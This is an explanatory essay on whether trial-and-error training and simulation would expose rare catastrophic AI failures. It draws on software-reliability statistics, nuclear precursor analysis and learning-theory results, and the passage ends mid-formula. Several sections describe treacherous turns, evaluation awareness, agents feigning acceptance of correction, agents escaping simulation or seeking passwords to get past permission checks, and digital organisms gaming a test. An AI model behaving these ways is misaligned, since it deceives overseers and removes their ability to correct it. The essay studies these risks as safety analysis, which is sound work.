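# Would an AI system reveal rare catastrophic failures by trial and error in training and simulation?

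## The question and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a way of building AI systems by trial and error. A program acts and receives a score, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program makes mistakes as it learns, and much of its training can take place in simulation, where mistakes do little harm. Some researchers infer that a capable system would attempt its worst actions, or come close to them, while people could still notice and correct them. Others reply that the failure that matters most might not occur until it is too late to undo.

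### Learning by trial and error

The learner, or agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures success as its designers defined it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a single game or drive. Over many episodes, training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

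Nobody tells the agent which actions are right, so it has to explore by taking actions that do not look best on current information to find out where they lead. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of accident risks in machine learning, that common exploration methods do nothing to avoid danger. One method sometimes picks an action at random, and another treats every untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise.

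An agent that looks after an organisation's servers might be told to free disk space and given one point for each gigabyte it frees. It can compress old log files, which earns 5 points, or delete the largest folder it finds, which earns 20. On most servers the largest folder holds temporary files, but on one it holds the only copy of the organisation's records.

Suppose the training process keeps an estimate of each action's value, starting at zero, and after every attempt moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward received. One round of compression raises the estimate for compression to 0.5. One harmless deletion raises the estimate for deletion to 2, so the agent now prefers deletion. Then it deletes the records. The designers have set a penalty of 1,000 points for destroying them, so the reward is −980 and the estimate for deletion falls to −96.2. The agent rightly stops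 deleting folders, but only after destroying the records, and it could not have predicted the penalty from the earlier rewards and estimates.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) state in *Trial without Error* that a "model-free" learner without prior knowledge will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received the bad result. Model-free learners adjust their behaviour from rewards without building a model that predicts what an action will do.

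A penalty for deleting one important folder may carry over to others if the agent's policy responds to features the folders share. Some generalization of this kind is needed in any case, because no list of past mistakes can cover every catastrophic action. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which studies how a person can block an agent's dangerous actions, notes that in a realistic setting there are infinitely many catastrophic actions.

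Prior knowledge can let an agent avoid a mistake without first making it. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. An agent built on a language model has, in effect, read many books about data loss before it first works on a server, so it may avoid deleting records without ever having deleted any. But the same knowledge would also let an agent carry out a harmful plan it had never practised, and nobody would see any clumsy early attempts. Much of the disagreement is about how much of a capable system's behaviour comes from practice and how much from prior knowledge.

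### Catastrophic failures, decisive failures and near misses

A catastrophic failure is an action so harmful that it must not happen even once. This definition follows Paul Christiano's 2016 post *Learning with catastrophes*, which also sets out a formal model for avoiding such events. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if a human overseer would find it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that hits a pedestrian while learning to drive has failed catastrophically, whereas one that drives too slowly has only performed badly.

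"Not even once" is a stricter requirement than a low average penalty, and ordinary reinforcement learning optimises average reward. Suppose the largest folder holds the records in one episode out of 10,000. The 1,000-point penalty then lowers the average reward for deletion by only a tenth of a point, to 19.9, compared with 5 for compression. An agent that maximises average reward and cannot tell the folders apart will keep deleting. The designers can raise the penalty or help the agent distinguish the folders, but only if they know about the danger.

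A decisive failure is a catastrophic failure that also removes the chance to correct the system afterwards. The loss of the records could ruin the organisation, but it is not decisive, because the administrators can still switch the agent off, work out what happened and train a better one. It would be decisive if the agent had also locked every administrator out of every machine and kept running. Researchers in this area are most concerned about a system that takes power from the people responsible for it, on a scale that leaves nobody able to intervene.

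In a near miss, a system starts or approaches a catastrophic action but causes no catastrophe. For example, an agent issues a command to delete records, and a permission error stops it. How much warning near misses give depends on how late the accident can still be prevented. Saunders and colleagues distinguish "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a last-moment correction can avert, from those with earlier causes. In their example, the video game Pong, an agent at the edge of a forbidden zone can move its paddle away just in time, but an agent about to lose a point often made its critical error hundreds of frames earlier.

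The disk-space agent could fail in either way. It could issue a command to delete the records, which someone could see and block. It could also save space by deleting some of the backups a month before the original disk fails, and at no point would anything look like a near miss.

### What a simulator supplies

A simulator is a program that stands in for the real environment and returns the consequences of actions. It can run faster than reality, many copies can run at once, and errors do no harm. The disk-space agent could practise on a thousand simulated servers at the same time, wipe any of them, and start again from a fresh copy.

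Even people who recommend simulation disagree about how much it can do. Amodei and colleagues expect that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly. They suggest that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then act more cautiously outside it. Saunders and colleagues are more doubtful. They think that simulating humans accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people. They wrote before language models could play a user in a text conversation, so their objection is probably weaker for that kind of task now, though simulating an organisation is still much harder than simulating a convincing conversation partner.

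Whether a failure in simulation is harmless also depends on how well the simulator contains the system. *Online Learning 2*, a technical post on learning with catastrophes, observes that if a system can escape its training simulation, its developers can no longer safely let it fail there. Failures on an imitation server with a live network connection, for example, can affect the real world.

### The claim and the objection

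Rohin Shah, who heads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, stated the optimistic claim briefly in an online exchange that followed a 2019 interview with him. The participants were discussing the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and harmfully once nobody can stop it. Their example was a population of self-copying computer programs.

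Luke Muehlhauser recounts on his blog that a researcher named Ofria tried to stop these digital organisms from evolving faster replication by screening them in a separate test environment. When he made the test inputs match those of the normal environment, organisms appeared that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors then multiplied faster. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

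Shah doubted that this told anyone much about a takeover by an advanced AI system. He argued that the organisms were not trying to deceive anybody and that their behaviour arose through trial and error. A treacherous turn on the scale of an existential catastrophe presumably would not arise that way. If it did, the system must already have tried and failed to take over the world at least some of the time, and people must for some reason have ignored this obvious warning.

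Shah's claim is that if a system learns to take over by trial and error, failed attempts will come first. This seems almost undeniable, at least if the system has to practise the takeover itself and not only its component skills. But Shah himself expected the condition to be false. Concluding from his remark that training will expose the danger requires the further assumption that capable systems acquire their most dangerous behaviour through practice, which he did not state.

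Shah also gave another reason for optimism. In December 2025, he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he expected people to see many of the underlying problems in advance, such as the difficulty of overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, and to make progress on them early. He granted that a system that could tell when it had become powerful enough might do nothing "shady" until then, and that safety methods would have to handle this strategy.

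The objection is that a decisive failure can happen only once, so nobody can correct a system by letting it make that mistake. The system also may not produce a similar failure earlier, either because training never includes the situation that would trigger one or because the system holds back when that situation arises. Training could then remove every fault that people observe and leave the decisive one in place.

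### Four conditions

Training reveals and fixes a rare failure only if four conditions hold: the dangerous situation arises in training, the system attempts the dangerous action, a person or an automatic check recognises the attempt, and the correction holds in the real world. Each condition presupposes the ones before it, so the chance that all four hold is the product of four conditional probabilities. If each were 90%, for illustration, the product would be about 66%. Strong evidence about one condition can therefore leave the overall answer open.

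For the disk-space agent, the situation arises if some imitation servers hold a valuable folder that exists nowhere else. The simulator's builders have to think of that, or find it by deliberately searching for situations in which the agent fails. If every imitation server has a working backup, the agent can delete anything without lasting loss and learns that deletion is safe. Amodei and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch between training and use, in which a system may perform badly in unfamiliar conditions and still act with high confidence.

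Suppose the simulator includes the folder. Early in training, while the agent still acts more or less at random, it will probably delete the folder at some point. The designers learn from this how an untrained agent fails, but much less about what a skilled agent would do. The skilled agent may never touch the folder in simulation because compressing logs always frees enough space. On a real server that is completely full, the same agent might delete the records. It might also behave differently because it recognises when it is in a simulator, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the agent never tries to delete the records in simulation, the designers can't tell from its behaviour whether it never would or would do so only under conditions the simulator did not create.

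A deletion can go unrecognized as a failure even when it is fully visible. If the automatic scorer counts only free gigabytes, destroying the records earns 20 points, and training makes the agent more likely to do it again. This is worse than if the agent had never met the situation. A near miss is even easier to overlook, because a delete command that ends in a permission error leaves one line in a log that may have millions of lines.

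Finally, the correction has to survive the move from the simulator to real servers. An agent that has learned to check for a second copy before removing anything is well prepared for that move. An agent that has only learned to spare folders named "records" could still delete a real folder named "archive", and one that has given up deleting could still reformat a disk. The agent can also unlearn the correction. In the arithmetic above, the estimate for deletion fell to −96.2 after the disaster, but twenty harmless deletions during further exploration would raise it back above 5, the true value of compression, and the agent would start deleting again.

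A break in the chain removes the assurance that training would have caught the problem, though disaster need not follow. The agent may never encounter a full disk that holds the only copy of something, or may have no tendency to delete such a copy. In the case of the records, the administrators could discover afterwards that a correction had not worked and train the agent again. If the failure were decisive, they would discover this only when it happened, and nobody could then act on it.

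## What probability says about meeting rare events

Whether a system meets a dangerous situation in training and then attempts the dangerous action depends partly on the number of training episodes. A failure that happens once in a million episodes will probably not appear in a thousand, but very probably will in ten million. Engineers who assess aircraft software and nuclear reactors have used this arithmetic for decades, and much of what they have learned is about its limits.

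### The chance of at least one occurrence

Let p be the chance that a particular failure occurs in one episode. The chance that the episode passes without it is 1 − p. Suppose that p stays the same throughout and that the episodes are independent, so the outcome of one has no effect on the others. The chance that all N episodes pass without the failure is then 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that the failure occurs at least once is the remainder:

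1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When p is small, the chance of meeting the failure at least once in N episodes is very close to 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ, where e is about 2.718. It therefore depends almost entirely on Np, the average number of failures in N episodes. If p is one in a million and training lasts a million episodes, Np is 1 and the chance is 63%. The chance is below 100% because some million-episode runs contain more than one failure and others contain none.

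| Chance of failure per episode | 1 million episodes | 3 million episodes | 1 billion episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 63% |

Simulation makes large values of N practical. If 10,000 copies of a simulator each run at 100 times real time, they complete a million one-hour episodes in an hour. One copy running in real time would need 114 years. Three hours on the fast simulators would give a 95% chance of meeting a one-in-a-million failure, and about four months would give the same chance of meeting a one-in-a-billion failure. This is a point in favour of the optimists, because few industries have ever been able to test on that scale.

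In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies on test at ordinary speed, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average. Running the same copies 100 times faster would cut this to a little over a year.

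Butler and Finelli also found that accelerated testing helps most with systems that receive few inputs. Suppose each test takes a tenth of a second. A system that handles one input a day could reach the one-in-a-billion standard after 1.3 years of testing, but a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. Testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Anyone who ran a million hours of simulated episodes would have to check those outputs too.

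### What a clean run shows

Suppose that N episodes pass without a failure. The failure may be impossible, or it may just be rare. To see how common it could plausibly be, find the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so Np is about 3 and p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If N trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N.

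After a million episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is three in a million. If people then use the system a billion times, that rate would produce 3,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but a million episodes are too few to distinguish zero from 3,000. That might be an excellent record for a minor fault, but for an action that must not happen even once, the developers would need three billion episodes without a failure just to lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses. The same arithmetic determines how many test miles a self-driving car needs.

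Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They imagined an observer who starts out ignorant of the failure rate and updates on evidence. After any period without a failure, this observer should expect a 50% chance of a failure in the next period of the same length. After a million episodes without a failure, the observer should therefore expect a 50% chance of at least one in the next million and a 99.9% chance of at least one in the next billion.

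Those odds depend on the starting assumption, which gives no weight to the possibility that the failure rate is exactly zero. Someone with a good reason to think that an agent has no tendency to delete records could reasonably be more confident. Littlewood and Strigini accept that prior beliefs matter, and they show how strong those beliefs must be when the test is short. An observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, must have essentially the same confidence before the test begins. The test then adds very little, and the confidence is only as good as the reason for the original belief.

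### Limits of reliability testing

The aviation standard that prompted much of this work allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this standard leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. Like Butler and Finelli, they conclude that a system might meet the standard without anyone being able to show it by testing.

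Common faults appear early, so developers fix them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability by less. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with data from tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

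Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment on a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard once testers had removed 23 faults, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing in real time.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. This matters for reinforcement learning because training keeps changing the policy. A million training episodes test a long series of slightly different policies, and only the episodes since the last change test the one that people will use. Developers can freeze the policy and run a million more episodes,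 but they have to start counting again each time they retrain it.

One practical response is to avoid depending on such a reliable program. Littlewood and Strigini describe a British guideline for nuclear plants that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed more safety had to add separate protection.

Multiplying two safeguards' failure probabilities gives the chance that both fail only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they fail together once in ten million hours instead. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and testers who assumed independence would overrate the system's reliability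 by a factor of about 1,000. Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A second AI system that reviews the disk-space agent's commands might have the same weakness. If both systems learned from similar data, both could overlook the same valuable folder.

### When p is not a fixed number

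An agent's chance of failure changes as it learns. Suppose it starts at one in a million per episode and halves every 100,000 episodes. Even if training continues indefinitely, the expected number of failures is only about 0.14, and the chance of ever seeing one is about 13%. Extra episodes soon add almost nothing to the chance of seeing a failure, whereas they would eventually make one almost certain if the chance per episode stayed fixed.

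That is good news if the agent has learned to avoid the harmful action. But p may also fall because the agent meets the dangerous situation less often, even though it still responds the same way. The disk-space agent might learn to compress logs early, so that disks fill up in one training episode in a million instead of one in 1,000. When a disk does fill up, the agent still deletes the only copy of the records one time in ten. Its overall failure rate has dropped from one in 10,000 to one in ten million, and a million episodes without a failure would be unsurprising. On real servers, other programs may fill the disks as often as before. The failure rate would then return to one in 10,000, more than 30 times the upper bound that the rule of three gave in training.

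A very rare failure can also be a sequence of fairly common steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps in order, and an agent that acts at random has a 1% chance of taking each step once it has taken the previous one. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. In a million episodes, about 10,000 will include the first step, 100 the first two, and one the first three. The chance that any of them includes all five is 0.01%.

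The agent becomes much more dangerous as its skill improves. If its chance of taking each step rises from 1% to 10%, its chance of completing the whole sequence rises 100,000-fold, to one in 100,000. When this happens gradually, developers get some warning, because a million episodes at the higher rate would include about ten complete sequences. Shah's point about failed attempts holds up well in this kind of case. But an agent that plans might start the sequence in only 1% of episodes and then take each remaining step with a 90% chance, because it is pursuing the result. It would complete the sequence in about 0.7% of episodes, a rate that developers could not have predicted from any amount of data on the random agent.

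Finally, p may be zero in training and above zero in use, for example when every imitation server has a working backup. The rule of three still gives a correct bound for the imitation servers, but none for real ones. Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that nobody could yet predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Importance sampling, which simulates rare situations more often than they occur and then reweights the results, can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed, but only for situations the simulator can produce.

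### Estimating accident rates from near misses

In the five-step example, a million episodes would almost certainly not include the catastrophe, but they would include many partial sequences. An analyst who knew the chance of each remaining step could use those partial sequences to estimate how often the whole sequence would occur. Researchers have tried a related approach with language models, forecasting rare behaviour from the largest probabilities they observe.

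The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used near misses in this way for decades. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island (Sattison 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). The program looks for precursors to reactor core damage. A precursor can be an event, such as the loss of outside electrical power, or a hidden weakness, such as a backup generator that would not have started if needed. The category is therefore somewhat wider than near misses.

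The law requires plants to report such events. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an initial screening removes about 85% of the reports. Analysts assess the rest using a risk model of the particular plant. The model includes event trees, which start from an event such as a power loss and branch according to whether each safety function works. The analysts enter the failures that occurred, then multiply the probabilities of the further failures that would have led to core damage. They also allow for the chance that operators would have recovered the situation.

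For an event such as a power loss, the result is the chance of core damage given what had already happened, while for a hidden weakness it is the extra chance of core damage while the weakness lasted. The NRC generally counts anything at or above one in a million as a precursor, and anything at or above one in 1,000 as a significant one. One of the highest figures on its list is six in 1,000, for a set of faults at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002 that included cracked nozzles and damage to the reactor vessel head.

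Adding up such figures gives an estimate for the whole industry. Sattison reports that 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 implied severe core damage about once in 430 years of reactor operation. The precursors of 1980 and 1981 implied a rate of about once in 6,000 years, and he attributes the drop partly to more reliable systems and added protection. The second rate was too low to measure by counting accidents over two years.

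An estimate of total risk can depend heavily on a few events. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. If the analysts misjudged either of those two, the total could be badly wrong even if they were right about the other 72.

The same calculation would work for the disk-space agent. Suppose that in a million simulated episodes it issues 30 commands to delete the only copy of some records, and a permission check blocks every one. The engineers have surveyed the real servers and found that the check fails on one in 1,000. The estimated rate of loss is:

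30/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁸ per episode

A billion uses would then produce about 30 losses. Using the rule of three alone, the engineers would need 100 million episodes without a loss to show an upper bound that low.

This estimate required the survey as well as the 30 near misses. None of the near misses led to a loss, so by the rule of three the chance that a near miss becomes a loss could be as high as 3/30, or 10%. Multiplying that by the near-miss rate gives an upper bound of three in a million, the same bound that a million episodes without a loss would give. The improvement comes entirely from knowing how a blocked command could lead to a lost folder and how likely each remaining step is.

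Even the nuclear industry often lacks this knowledge. Sattison reports 28 precursors for 1990, and another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or came with too little information. In 2024, most of the NRC's plant models still did not include fires or floods inside the plant, so analysts had to judge those risks separately. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers often derive such models from the design, so the model can omit a mistake in the design.

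An AI agent may also try to get around whatever stops it. After a permission error, it might try a different command or look for an administrator's password, and analysts could not tell from a survey of permission settings how often it would succeed. Reactor operators improvise too, but they are trying to prevent the accident. If the agent instead deleted backups without being blocked, long before a disk failed, analysts who counted only blocked commands would find no near misses and estimate the risk at zero.

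## Mathematical results on learning to avoid catastrophes

Engineers can assess an existing system by counting its failures and near misses. Before a system exists, researchers in learning theory try to prove that a certain procedure will let a learner avoid catastrophes, or that no procedure can. Each proof depends on how the learner finds out what is dangerous. It may learn this from harmless failures in imaginary episodes, from dangerous experiments in the real world, or from someone who already knows what to avoid.

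### Learning from imaginary catastrophes

In Christiano's model of learning with catastrophes, an agent goes through a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent fails outright if any real episode produces a catastrophic transcript. Its performance therefore has two measures, the chance of a catastrophe and the total reward if there is none.

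During training, the designers can consult an oracle, which could be a human analyst, to judge whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can judge episodes that never happened, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the real world. Once the agent is acting in the real world, there is no time to consult the oracle. The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect the agent to handle them.

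Christiano also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. The agent aims to get as much reward as the best policy of this kind. In a "batch" version of the model, the agent first goes through many training episodes in which catastrophes are not penalized, and only its later performance counts. This version is very close to the optimistic claim about simulation.

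With unlimited access to the oracle, the designers could "harden" the agent before each real episode:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophe, add that transcript to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If it finds none, start the real episode.

The loop ends because each catastrophe in step 2 is a mistake by the agent, and a competent learner makes a limited number of mistakes before it learns to avoid them. Christiano bounds the number of these training examples by the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

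An exhaustive search would catch even an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because the agent can react only to what it observes, and one of the environments in the search looks exactly like the real one. If the agent acts partly at random, as Ofria's digital organisms did, the designers would have to run it many times in each environment.

Nobody could carry out this search for a realistic task, because the number of possible environments grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If the agent can receive any of ten observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to check. Checking a billion a second would take more than 3,000 years, and adding one more step would increase that to more than 30,000 years.

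Christiano therefore suggests replacing the search with a game, a form of adversarial training. The agent chooses actions, while a second AI system, the adversary, replaces the environment and chooses what the agent observes. The adversary wins if the oracle labels the transcript catastrophic. The agent then trains on that transcript with a reward of −1, and the adversary trains on it with a reward of +1. When the adversary loses, it trains on the transcript with a reward of −1. The agent moves on to a real episode only after the adversary has lost N games in a row.

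Adversarial training rests on the hope that if a skilled adversary can't produce a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. For this to hold, the adversary must also imitate dangerous situations convincingly. An agent that can tell an imitation server from a real one could behave safely every time it faces the adversary and still delete real records, a failure the exhaustive search would have ruled out. Christiano thought the method had serious problems and would not work on its own, but he expected that designers could combine it with other methods. Researchers have since tried adversarial training on language models.

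Providing the oracle is also difficult. A person can judge the actions of a weak system, but a powerful one might do something catastrophic that looks harmless. Christiano proposes using a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training and can reliably understand what that system is doing. Building such a team may be as hard as the original problem.

One reader objected that a policy that is never catastrophic might not exist. If the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything computable, then any outcome the oracle counts as catastrophic will occur in some environment regardless of what the agent does. For example, a faulty server might wipe its own records even if the agent does nothing. Every policy then fails in some environment, so the hardening loop never ends.

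This objection doesn't apply to Christiano's oracle, because it also judges the agent's decisions. But the same reader pointed out that the agent then learns to avoid only the catastrophes it could have foreseen, and the oracle has to decide which ones those are. The reader also wondered whether this kind of training was necessary, since an agent that willingly accepts human correction should know enough to avoid catastrophes anyway. Another reader replied that without such training, the agent might only appear to accept correction during training, and the first reader found this persuasive.

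### Guessing where the danger lies

*Online Learning 2* develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's for finding rare catastrophes without an exhaustive search. It treats the task as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. The options are K "experts", each of which recommends an action in any situation. In an exploration phase, the learner can try any expert safely, because the consequences are simulated or overseers only evaluate the choice. It must then pick one expert for real use.

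Suppose the designers can tolerate one catastrophe in a million uses. The score for each expert is its reward minus a million points per catastrophe. If the learner draws situations as often as they occur in real use, it needs an enormous number of trials, because a single rare event can change an expert's average so much. For a standard method, the number grows in proportion to

K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

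where b is the largest possible reward, τ is the tolerable rate of catastrophe, ε is how far the chosen expert may fall short of the best one, and δ is the chance that the method fails.

The faster method uses importance sampling. For each expert, someone guesses which situations would lead to a catastrophe, and the learner draws situations from that guess. The method also caps the penalty, because an expert that reaches the cap is already ruled out. In the formula, a(b + ε) replaces 1/τ, where a is the largest factor by which the guess understates the share of any dangerous situation. If b is 1, ε is 0.1, τ is one in a million and a is 100, the squared term falls from about a trillion to about 12,000, so the learner needs roughly 80 million times fewer trials.

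This saving depends on a guess that gives some weight to every situation that could arise. If nobody imagines a server with only one copy of its records, the guess gives that situation no weight, a is infinite, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The post's author concedes that it may be very difficult to find a guess with "a grain of truth" for every expert and every situation. The learner also has to know how often each situation arises in real use, and at least one expert has to be perfectly safe.

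The proof also assumes that exploration is separate from real use, so the procedure fails if the system can escape its simulation. Very capable systems are the most likely to escape, and they are also the systems whose failures people would most want to see in simulation first.

### Traps and the cost of trying everything

When an agent learns in the real world, every failure has consequences. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of why this makes learning difficult. In one environment, action A earns a point every time, while action B moves the agent into what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where it will never earn anything again. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that starts with no information cannot tell which environment it is in, so any algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

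Most mathematical guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and ignoring damage done in earlier ones. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for such guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter. That is harmless in a simulator that resets after each episode, but she is considering tasks such as surgery, where simulated training may not be reliable enough.

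Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even a very lenient standard of success, asymptotic optimality, leads agents into traps. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position, regardless of how it got there. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets this standard easily, because nothing it could do would earn more reward.

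The theorem by Cohen and colleagues assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning no course of action that keeps reward close to the maximum for ever. Under that assumption, with probability 1, any event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a negligible chance. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it could not destroy itself.

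The proof starts with an agent that has tried an action, say, ten times in some recurring situation, always with poor results. Another computable environment would have looked identical so far but gives the maximum reward for ever after the eleventh try. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, and it can't if it never tries the action again, because it would never get that reward. The same reasoning applies after any number of tries, so the agent has to try every course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring.

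If each attempt at a dangerous action has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, an agent that keeps trying forever is certain to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that are optimal only on average over time, in which the agent may keep having opportunities to be destroyed, but not at a steady frequency.

One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never settle the question, but he thought it unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

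This result implies that such an agent would eventually attempt a harmful action if it kept getting the chance in simulation, as the optimists hope. But no penalty would deter it permanently, because the next attempt might always be the one that is rewarded, so it would keep trying after its designers had released it.

Practical systems do not have to meet this standard. Cohen and colleagues discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by its prior beliefs. It can decide that more exploration is not worthwhile. In a simplified example, one action always earns half a point, while another earns nothing until an unknown date, which may never come, and a full point from then on. The agent tries the second action early. If it tries again at step 100 and earns nothing, it estimates a 1 in 103 chance that the action will ever earn a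 point, and stops trying it. Whether such an agent stops exploring before it does something irreversible depends on its prior beliefs, so its designers still need a source of good ones.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn about danger from a person who already knows how to avoid it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching. They assume that the agent considers the true environment and the mentor's actual policy possible, and that it gives little weight to the very distant future. They then prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while its chance of handing over control falls to zero.

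Mentee does not need a mentor who can recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person may never take a very dangerous sequence of actions, because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. Researchers have tried letting people block an agent's actions in Atari games, but this argument is a reason for the agent to copy what people do as well.

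A guarantee that an agent will be safe in the limit still permits a disaster on the first day. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, an online post about agents that learn what people value, discusses whether designers can aim for anything stronger. It argues that nobody can promise lifelong safety with probability 1, because cosmic rays could in principle flip every relevant bit in a computer's memory. Kosoy replied in the comments that her method gives more than a guarantee about the limit.

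In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent either acts itself or delegates the decision to an advisor and watches what the advisor does. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap and must have at least a small probability ε of taking the best long-term action. An administrator freeing disk space could be the advisor even if they often chose clumsy methods, as long as they sometimes chose the best one and never deleted the only copy of anything.

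The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's habits. From time to time it picks one according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor might take that action. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. If the advisor takes the action, the agent can reject the hypotheses under which the advisor would never take it. If the advisor repeatedly does something else, the hypotheses under which the advisor might take it become less likely. The agent discards any hypothesis that becomes too unlikely, so there is a small chance that it will discard the true one.

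Kosoy proves a bound on regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its average regret per step is at most of order H^(−1/4), and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent that plans 10,000 steps ahead delegates about 10 times and loses at most 0.1 units of reward per step on average. One that plans 100 million steps ahead delegates about 100 times and loses at most 0.01 units.

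These numbers look very good for a method that never has to enter a trap to learn about it. However, the theorem requires a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, and its constants grow with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, which is a billion for a million hypotheses. The advisor also has to be safe in every state, including states that only a highly capable agent could reach. In the discussion of asymptotic safety, Kosoy describes an extension that allows the advisor a small chance of error. She considers the extension important because people would want an advanced AI system to stop other dangerous systems, which the advisor could not do alone.

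### Situations that never repeat exactly

A real agent may never see exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many situations and make avoiding catastrophe the agent's only goal. At each of T steps, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its score for each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of the scores is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T steps.

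The agent never sees these scores, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues want both the agent's total added risk, compared with the mentor's, and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help to go to zero as T grows.

To transfer advice from one situation to another, they assume what they call local generalization. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, y) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action y in situation x. Then for any two situations x and x′:

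|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

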